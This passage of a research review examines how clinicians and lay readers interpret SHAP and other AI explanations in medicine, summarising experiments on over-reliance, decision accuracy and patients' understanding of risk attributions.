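Clinicians check attribution outputs against their own judgement. In the German interviews, the heart specialists compared the SHAP values with their own experience. Rahman's participants trusted a tool more when its output matched their own reasoning. Kahn, Perer and their colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians decide on real sepsis cases using an AI's treatment recommendations. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI. As Haas and colleagues describe the study, the clinicians weighed parts of the advice against their own judgement rather than simply adopting or dismissing it, and found comparisons between alternative treatments especially persuasive.

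Clinicians have described these habits, or researchers have observed them at work, but this evidence does not show how well the habits protect patients. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, an accurate model predicted a lower risk of kidney disease for older patients because all the patients were in hospital. A clinician who checked the attribution chart against medical knowledge would see that older age lowered the predicted risk, when they would expect it to raise it, and might reject a good prediction. A faulty model would pass the same check if its top features happened to look sensible.

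The German specialists also asked for normal ranges and trends, which SHAP does not provide. Its reference population may consist of sick people, as it does in the sepsis tool, so a normal value can get a long bar and an abnormal value a short one. The FDA summary includes a warning that clinically abnormal values may contribute little when other features contribute more. The tool's screen partly addresses this by marking values outside the normal range in red, with an arrow for high or low.

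Trends are harder to add. Two patients may have the same creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, but in one it has been stable for years and in the other it has doubled since yesterday. If the model uses only the latest value and the patients are otherwise alike, their attribution bars are identical, even though a doctor would treat them very differently. A designer can show the earlier readings beside the chart, but the model didn't use them to make the prediction.

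Clinicians may also interpret attribution outputs as causal, although the method does not identify causes. This is an inference from indirect evidence. The heading "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" sounds as if high sodium makes sepsis more likely, when it only raised the model's estimate. The cachexia clinician expected an explanation to include advice on nutrition.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* describes a model that predicts whether diabetes will go into remission after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution rated its SHAP explanations on seven items. Average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60, with 4.60 for how well the ranking fitted clinical experience. The clinicians generally thought the explanations could help to plan care after the operation. The charts included snacking and how often patients ate,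 and a clinician who saw them could easily go on to advise a patient to stop snacking. That may be good advice, but the SHAP values are not evidence for it. The paper calls the rankings specific to the model and says that the ratings do not show any clinical benefit.

A clinician's causal story can also improve on the chart. A kidney specialist who saw insulin at the top of Carriero and colleagues' chart would probably recognise it as a sign of diabetes and would not consider stopping it, so the specialist's knowledge would prevent the harm. A clinician from another field might know less about this but still read the direction of every bar correctly, and would then score as well as the specialist on a comprehension test.

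Researchers rarely study what clinicians do with an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, counted 64 studies that reported explanation methods, most often SHAP, but few linked the output to treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour. It would not be difficult to test directly how clinicians read these outputs. Researchers could show them an attribution chart from a simulated model whose true causes are known, then ask what would happen to the patient if each feature changed.

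## Do explanations lead to better clinical decisions?

Explanations improve some clinicians' decisions and worsen others', and the average gain in experiments has been small. The effect also depends on whether the system's advice is right, so averaging over all cases can hide the harm that wrong advice does.

Researchers often merge four outcomes that can move in different directions.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Why a high score is not enough |
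|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ask people whether they trust the system | The system may not deserve it |
| Reliance | See how far decisions move towards the advice | The advice may be wrong |
| Accuracy | Compare decisions with a correct answer | The average can rise while wrong advice misleads more people |
| Rejecting wrong predictions | Look only at cases where the system is wrong | Someone who ignores all advice also scores well |

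*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Doctors may follow a system they distrust because they are tired, or overrule one they trust because they know the patient well.

Over-reliance means following a system's output even when it is wrong. For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues measure it by checking whether the person's estimate before seeing the advice was closer to the truth than the model's. Suppose a pregnancy has lasted 210 days, a clinician estimates 190 from a scan, and a model then gives 200. The model is closer, so moving towards 200 is appropriate reliance and staying at 190 is under-reliance. If the model gives 240 instead, the clinician was closer, and moving towards 240 is over-reliance. Even a move to 205, which improves the estimate, counts as over-reliance,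 because the definition depends on whether the clinician had good reason to move, not on how accurate the final estimate is.

### Most evaluations ask for opinions

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies in which people tried out explanations in clinical decision support. Twelve studies used SHAP, the most common method, and three used LIME. Sixteen relied mainly on questionnaires, and most of the others used interviews or asked clinicians to think aloud as they worked. The studies had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had 30 or more. Studies with so few participants can reveal that a screen is confusing, but they can rarely show whether decisions improved by a few percentage points.

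Clinicians' views were mostly positive in 20 studies and neutral in 11, and no study reported a negative view overall. The lack of negative results may partly reflect which studies get published, since the survey took papers only from leading conferences and journals. Explanations generally raised trust and confidence in diagnoses, but they also frequently added to clinicians' mental workload. Less experienced clinicians found them demanding in one study, and in another, senior clinicians had more trouble fitting the system into their routine.

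Clinicians who liked a tool did not always change their decisions. One of the reviewed tools predicted ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm, and used LIME to list the most important features. Clinicians said such a tool could make them more confident in what they did, but many did not change their decisions.

The survey itself shows how easily trust and accuracy get mixed up. Its largest category, "Improvements in Risk Assessments", includes an experiment by Chanda and colleagues (2024), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Explanations made the dermatologists more confident and more trusting than the AI's diagnosis alone did, but Gambetti and colleagues report that the explanations did not significantly improve the 116 participants' accuracy.

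### A list of features did not change drug doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) provides the closest evidence on attributions for patient records. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases on a computer. Some cases showed only the patient's data. Others also showed the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that mattered most to the recommendation.

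| Information added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding the feature list had no measurable further effect. In the experiment on ordering blood before surgery, by contrast, SHAP values made doctors follow the advice more closely. The feature list may have been too basic to persuade anyone, or the recommendation alone may already have changed the doctors' prescriptions as much as they were willing to change them. Several doctors also commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. How feature attributions affect doctors' reliance on a model's advice therefore seems to depend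 on the task and on whether the listed features make medical sense to them.

The sepsis study could not show whether the doctors decided better, because experts do not agree on the right doses.

The doctors rated the feature lists low for usefulness, about 2 out of 5 on average. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained recommendations, so a questionnaire would have given the wrong idea of the lists' influence.

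### The average hides large differences between clinicians

Nicolson and colleagues chose a task with a correct answer. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated how long a pregnancy had lasted by looking at ultrasound images of the fetus's head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, and the explanation highlighted the matching regions to show that "this looks like that".

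| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates that agreed with the model (%) | 35 | 70 | 73 |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance (%) | | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate clearly reduced the error. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose slightly but reliably, while trust, if anything, fell. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was statistically significant.

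Clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations. With them, six of the ten made errors up to 7.1 days smaller than with the estimate alone, and the other four made errors up to 4.6 days larger. One clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

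These two cases also show why clinicians' error can fall without their judgement improving. The model's average error was 9.4 days, well below the clinicians' average at any stage, so they could have lowered their average error just by copying it. An explanation that persuaded them to copy the model more often would have looked like a success here, but would have done harm with a poor model.

Nothing the researchers knew in advance, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. But the clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved. This is more encouraging than the sepsis result, although it comes from only ten people.

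The study has two further weaknesses. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement in the last stage. The clinicians were working outside their training, because sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus rather than by judging its appearance.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a small but statistically significant gain from explanations in a larger experiment, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI system's help. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. Individual results were again mixed. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, but a hospital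 could not assume that every dermatologist would benefit.

### Do doctors use explanations to spot unsafe advice?

People often defend explanations as a safety check, arguing that a doctor who receives bad advice will read the explanation, notice that something is wrong and reject the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor et al., 2024) tested part of this sequence by recording where doctors looked.

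Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. Each treated six patients with sepsis. They examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw recommended doses on a large screen, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerously high or low. Around each recommendation were four explanations:

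- the five most important features
- the predicted effect of the dose on short-term mortality
- a sentence on how much better the dose was than the alternatives
- the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation

The physicians' eyes rested on the screen an average of 704 times when the advice was safe and 962 times when it was unsafe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The average number of times their eyes rested on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, probably because the doses clashed with their own judgement rather than because an explanation revealed the problem.

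The explanations could hardly have helped physicians tell safe doses from unsafe ones, because each patient's explanation was the same for both. The experiment therefore shows that physicians did not clearly turn to explanations when advice looked wrong, but not whether a more revealing explanation would have helped them. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a physician with no strong view of their own might need more help with a subtler mistake.

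This kind of advice does affect treatment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a similar simulation, in which physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation.

### Right and wrong advice about skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of right and wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

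In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI diagnosed ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its diagnosis and confidence level. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map of the image regions that mattered most, similar images with the same diagnosis, a short written explanation, or nothing else. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, wrote the text.

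Participants got 69.7% of the answers right on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how much each version changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

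Every explanation increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. The written explanation increased both the most, and its extra loss compared with the diagnosis alone was statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was right.

The last column looks favourable only because the AI was usually right. If it is right with probability $p$, the average change with written explanations is

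$$13.4\,p-21.1\,(1-p)$$

At $p=10/12$ this gives the 7.7 points in the table. If people reacted to each right or wrong diagnosis in the same way, the gain would fall to zero at an accuracy of about 61%. Below about 58%, written explanations would leave people worse off than the diagnosis alone. An explanation that looks helpful in a test with an accurate model could therefore do harm with a less accurate one, or with the same model in a hospital where it performs badly.

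In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They had to type in up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when physicians saw only the AI's diagnosis and 17.7 when they also saw a written explanation. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanation helped.

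When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, whichever explanation they saw. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from the images the AI got right. These made up about 80% of the main test, which implies that accuracy on them rose by roughly 32 points with the diagnosis alone and 22 points with a written explanation.

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they check it against their own knowledge. This result is only weak evidence for that explanation, though it may be true. The doctors were right only about one time in nine, so they had very few correct answers that wrong advice could change. The lay people, who chose between two answers, had many more. Nagendran and colleagues cite a test of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong answer to a dermatology problem.

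Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer test of expertise. They defined "deferential" participants as those who were right only on images where the AI was right, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. But a person who doesn't know the answer will also be wrong whenever the AI is. The measure therefore can't separate following the AI from not knowing the answer, which may be why deferential participants had also done worse before they saw any advice.

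When people see the AI's answer may also matter. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first increased the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's. This takes little effort and seems sensible, although final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

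### Catching errors or adding persuasion

The best argument for explanations, which has some experimental support, is that they let people find mistakes they couldn't see from the prediction alone. Students in a test by Ribeiro and colleagues stopped trusting an image classifier once LIME showed that its predictions were based on snow. Gambetti and colleagues describe a similar result with radiologists, who learned false lessons from working with an inaccurate system, but learned fewer when it showed which parts of the image it had used. In both cases, people could see from the image that the highlighted region was the wrong one.

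Other experiments have failed to find this protection. Nagendran and colleagues cite one on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations. They also cite a study of people outside medicine that helps explain why. Advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but poor explanations increased its influence as much as good ones did. The participants may have taken any explanation as a sign that the advice was sound.

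Explanations might also help people judge how confident to be. A doctor who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or refer the patient, so confidence that matches accuracy is useful even when accuracy stays the same. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. Part of this rise may come from their very low accuracy without the AI, which left few correct answers for their confidence to match. But when the AI was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with written explanations than with the other versions.

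Written explanations had the opposite effect on lay people, weakening the link between their confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The case against explanations is therefore strongest for readers who cannot check them. For clinicians, the evidence supports a small gain in accuracy on some image tasks and perhaps confidence that better matches their accuracy. A hospital that adds explanations mainly to stop doctors from following bad predictions is relying on the benefit with the least evidence.

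### From pictures and text to patient records

Most of these experiments used images, so their percentages do not apply to a SHAP chart of a patient's record. A dermatologist can see whether a highlighted border is irregular. A clinician who reads "+6 for blood pressure" can check that the pressure is high, but cannot check whether 6 is the right amount.

The written explanations also differ from SHAP in how they were produced. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the diagnoses, including the wrong ones, and asked it to justify them, so nothing tied the text to how the diagnostic model had worked. SHAP values are calculated from the model's own predictions, and a bar chart gives a less complete account than a paragraph. But some systems now add a written interpretation to the chart, as the blood-ordering experiment did, and that text could persuade readers of a wrong prediction in the same way.

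Over-reliance is also harder to detect when a model predicts a risk rather than a diagnosis. A mole is either melanoma or not, but if a patient with a predicted risk of 25% stays healthy, that does not prove the prediction wrong, because most patients with that risk should stay healthy. To detect over-reliance, researchers would have to use simulated patients whose true risk they know, or a model they have deliberately made inaccurate for some group of patients. They could then test whether clinicians who have the SHAP chart correct the inaccurate predictions more often than clinicians who see only the number.

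Studies still need to score right and wrong advice separately, and to report individual results as well as the average. If Xu and colleagues had reported only overall accuracy, written explanations would have looked like the best choice for lay people.

Better decisions in an experiment may not make patients healthier. Xu, Nicolson, Nagendran and their colleagues used photographs, stored scans, past cases and a mannequin, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. To measure the effect on health, hospitals could randomly assign clinicians to see predictions with or without explanations and compare their patients' outcomes. Both groups would need the same predictions; otherwise the trial would mostly measure the value of the model.

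## What do patients and other lay readers take from an attribution?

Most lay readers can tell from an attribution which features mattered most. Many also believe it shows them what to change, but an experiment that tested this belief found little support for it.

### A refused loan

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. They had asked for €1,500 over 26 months, had worked for five years and owned a car. Each of four groups of 100 people got different information about the refusal:

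- no explanation
- a chart of Shapley values, with green bars for features that had helped the application and red bars for features that had hurt it
- two counterfactuals, which stated that the bank would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or a repayment period of less than 12 months
- the algorithm's whole points system, under which the applicant had 201 points and needed more than 210

Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each topic for a score from 0 to 2.

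| | No explanation | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals | Points system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.90 |
| Knew whether a feature had helped or hurt (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Felt able to change the application to get the loan (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| Chose the better change (0–2) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| Felt able to predict other cases (1–7) | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |
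| Predicted other cases correctly (0–2) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.22 |

People shown the Shapley chart were the best at telling whether a feature had counted for or against the application, which is what the chart was designed to show. They also felt more able to act than people given no explanation. But they were hardly any better at choosing a change, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

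One test question asked whether to change a €1,500 loan to €3,500 or €1,000. The right answer was €3,500, because larger loans in that range improved the model's prediction. A bar for the amount shows whether €1,500 helped or hurt, but not how another amount would change the prediction, and common sense suggests asking for less. People with the Shapley chart scored below the 1.0 that someone would average by tossing a coin between the suggested changes, though they could also answer "I don't know", which earned nothing. A question with such a counterintuitive answer is a hard test of the chart, but a borrower who could guess the right change wouldn't need an explanation to find it.

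The counterfactuals contained both right answers, yet people who read them got only about half of the questions right. Some may not have read carefully, and others may not have believed that a bank would rather lend more. They were also worse than people with no explanation at predicting other cases, such as what would happen if the applicant had life insurance instead of a car. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to two features and away from the rest, and warns that companies could use them to withhold information. The scores are consistent with this effect on attention, but the experiment did not test for manipulation.

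People given the points system could look up how any change would affect the score. For example, a loan of €3,500 would earn 52 points instead of 43, and a term of eight months would earn 19 instead of 9. Such a lookup only works for a model small enough to print as a table. The points came from a logistic regression, while the other explanations described a neural network. To keep the comparison fair, John-Mathews chose an applicant whose Shapley explanation was the same for both models.

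The experiment used one imaginary loan and based each tested score on two questions, so its figures do not carry over to patients. A health chart might mislead less about direction, since a patient who sees "smoker, +7" already knows that quitting would help. With a less familiar entry, such as sodium or creatinine, the same patient might be as unsure as the borrower whether the value should go up or down.

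### What readers add to a chart they understand

The closest test with health predictions, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), examined what people infer beyond the explanation itself. The study showed 200 UK adults explanations of models that sort people into high and low risk of a chronic disease. Nearly four in five knew little or nothing about machine learning. One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole.

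For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The bar chart gave enough information to judge one of them, for instance that glucose was the model's most important factor. It did not give enough to judge the other, for instance that raising a person's body mass index (BMI) and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes, because the bars show how much the model relies on BMI but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

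With the bar chart, 68% of participants judged the settled statement correctly. The paper's regression results imply that only about one in five recognised that the chart left the other statement open, and those who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading, with 53% judging the settled statement correctly and 39% recognising that the other was open. Participants also rated the bar chart as easier to understand. Readers may be less likely to ask what a chart leaves out when they find it easy to understand.

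Some of these errors are less serious than they look. People who know that high BMI goes with diabetes may have answered from that knowledge, and they would have been right about the disease. Such a guess is dangerous when it is wrong, as it would be for insulin in the simulated kidney model. A SHAP chart for one patient shows whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, so readers don't have to guess the direction, but they could still misread the chart as showing what would happen if a feature changed.

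Tešić and Hahn (2022, *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*) tested whether explanations change what people recommend. In two experiments, 364 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some were told only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Others also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend each change.

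People who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than people who had seen only the prediction. They did not think the factors were better at predicting salary, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about what would work. In the first experiment, the effect was small overall and absent for education and job sector, which people already considered worth changing. In the second experiment, participants who also read a note that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes, recommended the changes about as strongly as people who had seen no counterfactuals.

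Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in fields that people know less well, as most patients do medicine. Nearly everyone can see that an office plant won't raise a salary, but few people without medical training could say whether insulin harms the kidneys. The experiments did not include attributions, so they do not show whether a SHAP chart has the same effect.

### Bars, sentences and the feeling of understanding

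*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1, using QCancer, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion-1 resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline value and records how much the prediction changes, which is the same calculation as changing one entry in the invented patient's record.

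One of their fictitious patients, Joyce, is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with a predicted 31.9% risk of oesophageal or stomach cancer. Occlusion-1 gives these figures for her.

| Feature | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age 65 (baseline 40) | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| BMI of 30.6 (baseline 25) | −2.2 |

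Like the drops in the invented patient's prediction, these figures overlap. They add up to about 108 points, more than three times Joyce's total risk of 31.9%, so a reader who took them for shares of that risk would be confused. Three of the five largest figures are for symptoms, and relieving those symptoms would not remove a tumour.

The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. All of them saw SHAP as a bar chart. Half also saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart, and the other half saw it as a list of sentences, such as "heavy smoking increased this risk by 17.675%". They rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10.

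| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public felt they understood Occlusion-1 better as sentences than as a bar chart, although the numbers were the same. When Occlusion-1 and SHAP were both shown as charts, neither the public nor the students reported clearly better understanding of one than the other. Rago and colleagues conclude that format, rather than content, is often the critical factor. The students, however, trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart, and did not clearly trust the sentences more than either chart.

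Participants could feel that they understood an explanation without knowing what its percentages measured. A note above each explanation defined them, and on the next page participants had to pick the right definition from four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The paper reports odds, which convert to success rates of about 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 among the public, and about 24% and 39% among the students. Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three cases out of four, which only required finding the longest bar.

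The definition test combined the two Occlusion-1 formats, so it does not show whether sentences improved real understanding. Rago and colleagues did not show participants SHAP in sentences because they could not see how to word it both faithfully and simply. A clinician who has to explain a SHAP value to a patient during a short appointment faces the same problem.

Some developers now use language models to write this kind of text. In a preliminary study, *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that lay readers' average clarity rating rose from 1.55 for SHAP alone to 2.64 with a generic explanation and 3.28 with text written for the case. Doctors rated every version highly. These ratings are again opinions about clarity. In the dermatology experiments, lay people followed wrong diagnoses more often when the diagnosis came with a written explanation.

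### When people can try the changes themselves

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which lay people consistently rated their own understanding of an explanation lower after they had to use it. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) reports a small study in which, by contrast, participants often understood a risk prediction screen better than they had first believed. The screen showed fifteen people a predicted risk of type 2 diabetes, the population average and a waterfall chart of the features behind the difference. They could also change age, weight and smoking status to see how the prediction changed. The researchers compared participants' ratings of their own understanding with scores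 for their answers in interviews. Participants still had trouble with unclear terms, ambiguous descriptions of risk and insufficient explanations of the inputs.

The controls may explain part of the contrast with John-Mathews's borrowers, who had no way to try another loan amount. Someone who changes the weight entry sees how the prediction changes, without having to work it out from a bar. But the study did not compare versions with and without the controls, and the participants were friends, classmates and relatives of the researchers, with an average age of 28. An older patient with little experience of charts might struggle more.

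Numbers may also change people's beliefs less than designers hope. Ngai and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which people looked at their personal risk figures and remembered them to some extent, but still relied mostly on what they already believed.

### What patients ask for

Surveys and interviews show that people strongly want to know the reasons for a prediction. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 500 US adults about what they would value in an AI system used to support treatment for depression. About 80% said it was very important to understand which individual factors were driving their risk, a higher share than for any other item.

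Greater accuracy reduced people's demand for reasons but did not eliminate it. If a program made the right mental health diagnosis 90% of the time but could not explain it, 77% of respondents would feel uncomfortable receiving its diagnosis. At 98% accuracy, 58% still would.

These answers do not show that people want SHAP charts. Respondents answered a question about factors that drive a person's risk, and many probably had the causes of their illness in mind, which an attribution does not identify. Nobody in the survey saw an explanation, so we cannot tell from their answers whether they could have used one.

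In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth, along with health professionals and AI developers, about a tool that predicts depression after childbirth. The patients and health professionals saw a sample result for an imaginary patient whose risk was just above 30%, the level at which the tool recommends preventive treatment.

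Patients generally wanted to see all the features, including those they could not change. One patient said they were all helpful but would have changed the wording. Feature names copied from medical records, such as "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy), may mean nothing to a patient. Health professionals suggested including features that lower the risk as well as those that raise it, and one said clinicians tend to mention only what is wrong.

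Some patients misunderstood the risk score that the features were supposed to explain. One assumed that preventive treatment began at a risk of 75% or 80%. The same patient imagined scoring 100, taking it for a pass, and then wondering why child protection services had come. A patient who mistakes a high risk for a good result will also misread every bar showing a feature's contribution to it. The professionals had trouble deciding how to respond to the score. One could see that the risk was above the threshold but did not know whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or the psychiatrist.

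Patients also want to know their next steps. An attribution doesn't include treatment options, prognosis or what to do or ask next. Research cited by Ngai and colleagues, based on a survey of 203 people and 13 interviews, found that this information could help patients understand their laboratory results.

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked whether the source of advice affects people's willingness to follow it. They presented 1,185 US adults with six medical decisions, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI.

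People trusted a doctor working alone the most and a doctor using AI the least. They were also somewhat less likely to say they would follow advice from a doctor using AI than from one using a calculator. When asked which they preferred, 40% to 54% chose the doctor with a calculator, depending on the decision, and about 20% chose the doctor with AI.

This could reflect a wish for explanations, because participants had learned from the survey that calculators' predictions are easy to explain and that AI predictions are not always easy to explain. It could equally reflect unease about the word "AI". A study could separate the two by showing people the same prediction under both names, with and without an explanation. The categories "calculator" and "AI" also overlap, since Rago and colleagues used SHAP to explain QCancer, which is a regression model. Participants reported what they would do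 in an imagined situation, and they might act differently as patients.

### The full list, or only what can change?

Patients ask for the full list of features, but the experiments suggest that many would misread it. Showing only the changeable features can create a different misunderstanding. If the invented patient sees a baseline risk of 2%, a predicted risk of 25%, and bars for smoking and blood pressure but none for age, they could reasonably conclude that quitting smoking and lowering their blood pressure would bring the risk down to 2%. The model's lowest prediction for someone over 65 is actually 12%. The borrowers in John-Mathews's study also became worse at predicting other cases when their explanation covered only two features.

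A full list also lets patients check the record. Someone who quit smoking years ago can notice that the model still counts them as a smoker, and a patient can spot a wrong date of birth faster than a clinician can. Health professionals interviewed by Benda and colleagues complained that charts were often out of date, which makes this check more valuable.

Leaving age and family history off the chart could make blame worse, because a chart with only smoking, weight and blood pressure makes the whole risk look like the patient's own doing. A full chart shows the patient how much of the prediction comes from factors they did not choose.

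Other features can hurt the person who reads them. Benda and colleagues say that sensitive features such as marital status and BMI need care, but that they may also start useful conversations. A single mother who reads that being unmarried raised her predicted risk of depression may take it as a judgement on her life. Her marital status may only stand in for something unrecorded, such as having little help at home. A clinician could ask about support and perhaps arrange some, but the mother could not learn from the attribution that support might help.

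In the interviews, patients also feared that a prediction of mental illness could lead child protection services to take their child. Both patients and professionals thought that a high predicted risk could itself cause stress. A patient who fears losing their child might stop telling clinicians about their symptoms, and would then lose care.

The setting in which a patient reads the list may matter as much as its contents, because a list that starts a helpful conversation in a clinic could frighten the same patient if they read it alone. US law gives patients prompt access to their electronic health information, so they may see a prediction before anyone has discussed it with them. Some of the patients interviewed wanted this because it would give them time to prepare for the appointment. Others wanted a clinician to sit down with them and go through everything.

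The evidence on distress and blame is still thin, because it consists of worries that people voiced about an imaginary patient. In the experiments on understanding, too, Joyce was fictitious, the loan was imaginary, and the people who tried the diabetes screen used sample data. Someone who finds "previous depression" or "unmarried" on a list about themselves may read it very differently from a volunteer reading about a stranger.

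## What should an explanation contain for each reader?

An explanation should contain what its reader needs for their task. Developers, clinicians and patients use the same prediction for different tasks, and an attribution is most useful to developers.

| Reader's task | Question | What answers it | Is an attribution enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer checking the model | Does the model use its inputs sensibly? | Attributions for many patients, and accuracy in each group of patients | Often enough to find a fault, but not to rule one out |
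| Clinician deciding whether to rely on a prediction | How far off could this figure be for this patient? | The model's record on similar patients, and a check of this patient's data | No, but it can point to an entry worth checking |
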